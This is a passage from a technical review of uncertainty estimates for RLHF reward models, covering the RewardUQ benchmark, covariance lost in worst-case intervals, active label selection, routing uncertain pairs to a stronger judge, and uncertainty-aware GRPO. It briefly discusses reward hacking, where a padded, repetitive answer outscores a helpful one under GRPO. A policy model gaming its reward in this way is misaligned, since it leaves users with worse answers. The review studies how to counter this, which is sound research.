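| Bayesian linear head | Gaussian posterior over the last layer's weights | frozen |

The benchmark tuned every method on about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench. It also used two other training datasets, Skywork (about 77,000 comparisons) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000). The underlying networks were general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA ensemble and dropout ran only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require.

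Each method gives an answer a reward r and an uncertainty s, which define the interval r ± βs. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap, and ranks methods by

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

T is the share of predictions that are correct, and F is the share that are wrong. CT is the share that are both confident and correct, and CF is the share that are both confident and wrong.

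This score can favour a model with no uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts 80% of pairs correctly, and half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones count as confident. It scores 0.37. If all its intervals shrink to zero width, every prediction counts as confident and the score rises to 0.40. The benchmark first screened out badly calibrated settings, but a model with zero-width intervals could pass this screening if its predicted probabilities were accurate enough.

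No method scored best in every setting. The Bayesian linear head led in most but fell behind the ensemble of heads after training on UltraFeedback. Scores also depended heavily on the network. Both methods with frozen features did well on the Skywork models, whose features had already been trained to judge answers. On the general Qwen3 models, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the features. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

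Calibration was similar across methods. For the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, predicted win rates differed from actual ones by less than 10 percentage points on average, and the interval bounds were wrong by less than 1 point. The small error in the bounds is weak evidence of good calibration, because the measure penalises an upper bound only when the actual rate exceeds it, so intervals from 0% to 100% would have no error. Even so, this error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

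### How worst-case intervals lose the covariance

To get bounds on a win probability, *RewardUQ* combines the highest plausible reward for one answer with the lowest plausible reward for the other. The utility difference then has the range

(r − r′) ± β(s + s′).

This range ignores the covariance of the two rewards. When their errors go up and down together, as with the kernel k + 100 earlier, the correct standard deviation is much smaller than s + s′.

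Suppose two answers have features (c, 0.5) and (c, −0.5), where the first feature is something they share, such as the topic of the prompt. Raters only compare answers that share this feature, so it cancels from every comparison and its weight keeps its prior variance of 1. After the comparisons, the second weight has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.04. The utility difference then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, whatever c is. With β = 2, the ranges are as follows.

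| Shared feature c | Standard deviation of each reward | Win probability, with covariance | Win probability, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 65% to 80% | 65% to 80% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% to 80% | 5% to 99% |
| 10 | 10.00 | 65% to 80% | 0% to 100% |

No comparison between these answers could reveal anything about c, yet it decides whether the worst-case range is informative or useless.

Ensembles have the same problem. If one member scores two answers 3 and 2, and another scores them −2 and −3, both give a difference of exactly 1. But each answer's score has a standard deviation of 3.5 across the members, so the worst-case range for the difference is 1 ± 14. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to measuring uncertainty in single rewards. A large spread may only mean that the members have different constants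 for the prompt.

*RewardUQ* partly addresses this by penalising an ensemble member when its scores for a pair do not add up to zero. If they added up to exactly zero in every member, the worst-case range would be correct, as in the first row of the table. But when an answer appears in several pairs, its score generally can't meet this condition for all of them. The benchmark's description calls this centring crucial, yet tuning set the penalty to zero for three of the ten networks. Dropout uses the DPO reward, which fixes the constant by convention, so the spread of a single reward still depends on that convention.

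The Bayesian linear head has no centring penalty, and its worst-case bounds discard a covariance that H⁻¹ already contains. Using dᵀH⁻¹d would retain this covariance with no extra data and little extra computation. Bayesian RLHF retains it by calculating the variance of the win probability directly.

The benchmark's Bayesian head also replaces every pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in H with 1 to reduce the computation needed for updates, which narrows its intervals. The correct value is never above ¼, so the variance is at least about four times too small in directions that the comparisons measure well. The intervals can be too wide because of shared features and too narrow because of the missing weights, and good average calibration doesn't show that these errors cancel for any particular pair.

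### Choosing which answers to label

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of heads to reduce the number of labels developers need. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models write one answer each. The ensemble predicts each answer's reward, a rule selects two answers, and a large language model judges them on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they follow instructions. The ensemble then trains on the new judgments before the next batch.

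Two proposed rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, are designed to select pairs of answers with a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB selects the pair with the highest upper bound on the probability that one answer beats the other. DRTS draws two sets of rewards from the posterior, then pairs the best answer under one with the worst under the other. InfoMax selects the pair whose win probability has the widest range. The table shows improvements over the starting model, in percentage points. The fine-tuning column is an average over four benchmarks, and the last column gives accuracy on RewardBench 2.

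| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all answers | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random ones, which is at least five sixths fewer comparisons. The reduction was only about a third for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset without active selection.

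Most of the improvement seems to come from the gap in quality between the paired answers rather than from the uncertainty estimates. Pairing the best and worst of all 30 answers uses no uncertainty estimates and works almost as well. The ensemble mainly saves 28 of the judgments needed to find such a pair. Choosing by uncertainty alone gave worse fine-tuned models than random selection, and the improvement in reward models was within the range that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. BALD aims to learn the utility quickly, so these results don't refute it. Fine-tuning has a different goal and benefits from clear examples of good and bad answers, even when the result of comparing them is easy to predict.

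The tests may also have disadvantaged the uncertainty-based rules, because InfoMax and MaxMinLCB used worst-case bounds, whereas in the restaurant example MaxMinLCB used a bound on the utility difference itself. Suppose all rewards for a prompt share an error with a standard deviation of 5, independent of each answer's own error. Two answers whose own standard deviations are 0.2 and 1 then have total standard deviations of 5.00 and 5.10, so a rule that selects uncertain answers would treat them almost the same.

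The savings also depend on a language-model judge that scores each answer separately, so its labels always follow a consistent ranking. Human labels are noisier, so the savings could be different with them. The method requires 30 answers to every prompt, so it only makes sense where labels cost more than computing time.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 judges answers more accurately than an ordinary reward model but takes much longer. Xu and colleagues therefore use the reward model for most pairs and send only the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1. Because comparisons leave the reward's additive constant undetermined, they apply the Gaussian process to pairs of answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes the prompt and both answers as input, and random cosine features of its output approximate a squared-exponential kernel. The Gaussian process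 then estimates the expected reward difference, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the training data.

The kernel is not a difference kernel, so swapping the answers does not necessarily negate the score. Xu and colleagues correct this afterwards by averaging each score with the negative of the score for the swapped order.

The model was trained on 6,766 comparisons from HelpSteer2 and tested on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, whose answers are designed to expose a bias towards style. The table shows accuracy when the judge receives 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs and 44.1% of the RM-Bench pairs.

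| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| Random selection | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| Most uncertain | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| All | 92.3% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending only the uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the judge achieved 86% of the gain from sending every pair. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but selection by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy for the same running time. The effect on trained language models was smaller. With about 18% of pairs going to the judge, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, was 29.8% with uncertainty-based selection and 28.5% with random selection.

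The comparison with random selection shows that the uncertainty estimate is informative, but it doesn't show that a Gaussian process is necessary. A harder test would compare the method with sending the stronger judge the pairs whose predicted win probability is closest to 50%, which any reward model can do. Xu and colleagues have reason to expect their method to do better, since a stronger judge can't resolve a genuine tie but may know the answer when the reward model lacks data.

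### Uncertainty during policy training

Errors in a reward model matter most when training or selection favours the highest scores. If all answers to a prompt are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring answer of 10 is overrated by 1.5 on average, and the top-scoring answer of 100 by 2.5. Liu and colleagues describe a common defence, which is to subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each reward. A large shared constant weakens this defence by making the penalty nearly equal for every answer. Measuring each answer's uncertainty relative to a reference answer to the same prompt would avoid this.

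*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction to GRPO, a training algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and compares their scores. An answer's advantage is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the group's mean, and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. In the paper's example, a group of four answers has a mean score of 9. A helpful answer scores 8, which gives it an advantage of −0.15, and a padded, repetitive one scores 20, which gives it an advantage of 1.66, so training favours the wrong answer.

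Their reward model predicts an interval for each answer's rating. Conformal prediction, a way of calibrating intervals on held-out examples, sets the width so that about 90% of the actual ratings fall inside. The training algorithm treats a wide interval as a sign of noise. It estimates the group's true variance by subtracting the average noise variance from the observed variance. It then uses this estimate to standardise the scores and multiplies each result by

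true variance / (true variance + the answer's noise variance).

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the padded answer and 2 for the other three. The correction then reduces the padded answer's advantage from 1.66 to 0.38. But the helpful answer's advantage stays negative, moving from −0.15 to −0.20, because the algorithm still compares it with the ordinary group mean, which the padded answer has raised.

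The printed noise formula also mistakenly divides the interval's full width, rather than its half-width, by the Gaussian quantile, which makes the noise variance four times too large. In this example, the estimated noise variance would then exceed the group's total variance, and the prompt would have almost no effect on training.

This model learns from ratings instead of comparisons, so its rewards have an absolute level, and an interval for a single answer makes sense. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report results only for predicting ratings. On the half of HelpSteer's test answers with the least uncertainty, the model's predictions explain 54% of the variance in ratings. The best rival methods reach 53% on the halves they select, and an ordinary model reaches 36% on a random half. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of online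 policy training to future work, so there is little evidence yet that their correction produces better language models.

### Where the estimates fail

Policy training changes the answers that a reward model has to score. A conformal guarantee requires new answers to resemble the calibration answers, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may break it. A linear kernel can also give overconfident predictions far from the training data. Suppose a reward model with this kernel estimates that 100 extra words add 0.5 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.02. For an answer with 10,000 extra words, far longer than any in training, it predicts a gain of 50 with a standard deviation of 2, which puts the longer answer's win probability near 100%. A squared-exponential kernel on length would return to its prior there and predict a win rate near 50%.

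But no kernel can capture a difference that is absent from the features. If an answer with one wrong digit has almost the same features as the correct answer, the feature difference d is close to zero, and so is dᵀH⁻¹d. The model then predicts a tie with high confidence, even if it has little data about wrong digits.

Xu and colleagues' uncertainty scores were higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on the training data, as they should be when the data distribution shifts. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, worse than chance. Sending the most uncertain 44.1% of all RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 65.3%, but sending every pair raised it to 78.9%. Many of the remaining mistakes were therefore in pairs with fairly low uncertainty scores.

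When a preference model is wrong, extra data make its errors harder to notice. In Xing's example of uneven attention, the closest Bradley–Terry model predicts that B would beat A 53% of the time, although the true rate is 40%. After 10,000 comparisons of each pair, Laplace's method gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 54%. This interval measures only the uncertainty about which Bradley–Terry model fits best, not whether that model is right. Ensembles of Bradley–Terry models have the same problem, because all the members approach the same wrong answer as the data grow.

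### Do kernels beat simpler methods?

The evidence doesn't favour nonlinear kernels for predicting preferences. The Gaussian process layer of Xu and colleagues was slightly less accurate than an ordinary linear layer, at 87.3% against 87.7% on RewardBench and 68.0% against 68.7% on RM-Bench. Its advantage is that it estimates uncertainty, which the linear layer in that comparison didn't do.

Cercola and colleagues also compared Bayesian RLHF, which uses a neural network, with a Gaussian process that uses a Matérn kernel. Each method had to find the minimum of a standard test function from comparisons. In two dimensions, Bayesian RLHF's final error was 44% lower on average. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process program ran out of memory after 650 comparisons. That failure is weak evidence against kernel methods, because 650 comparisons involve at most 1,300 points, and a table of kernel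 values for that many points takes about 14 megabytes.

*RewardUQ* did not include a nonlinear kernel. The Bayesian linear head that led most of its rankings is a kernel method that uses the simplest kernel, a linear one, on features learned by a much larger model. It is an open question whether a squared-exponential kernel on the same features would give better warnings about unfamiliar answers, though the length example suggests it could.
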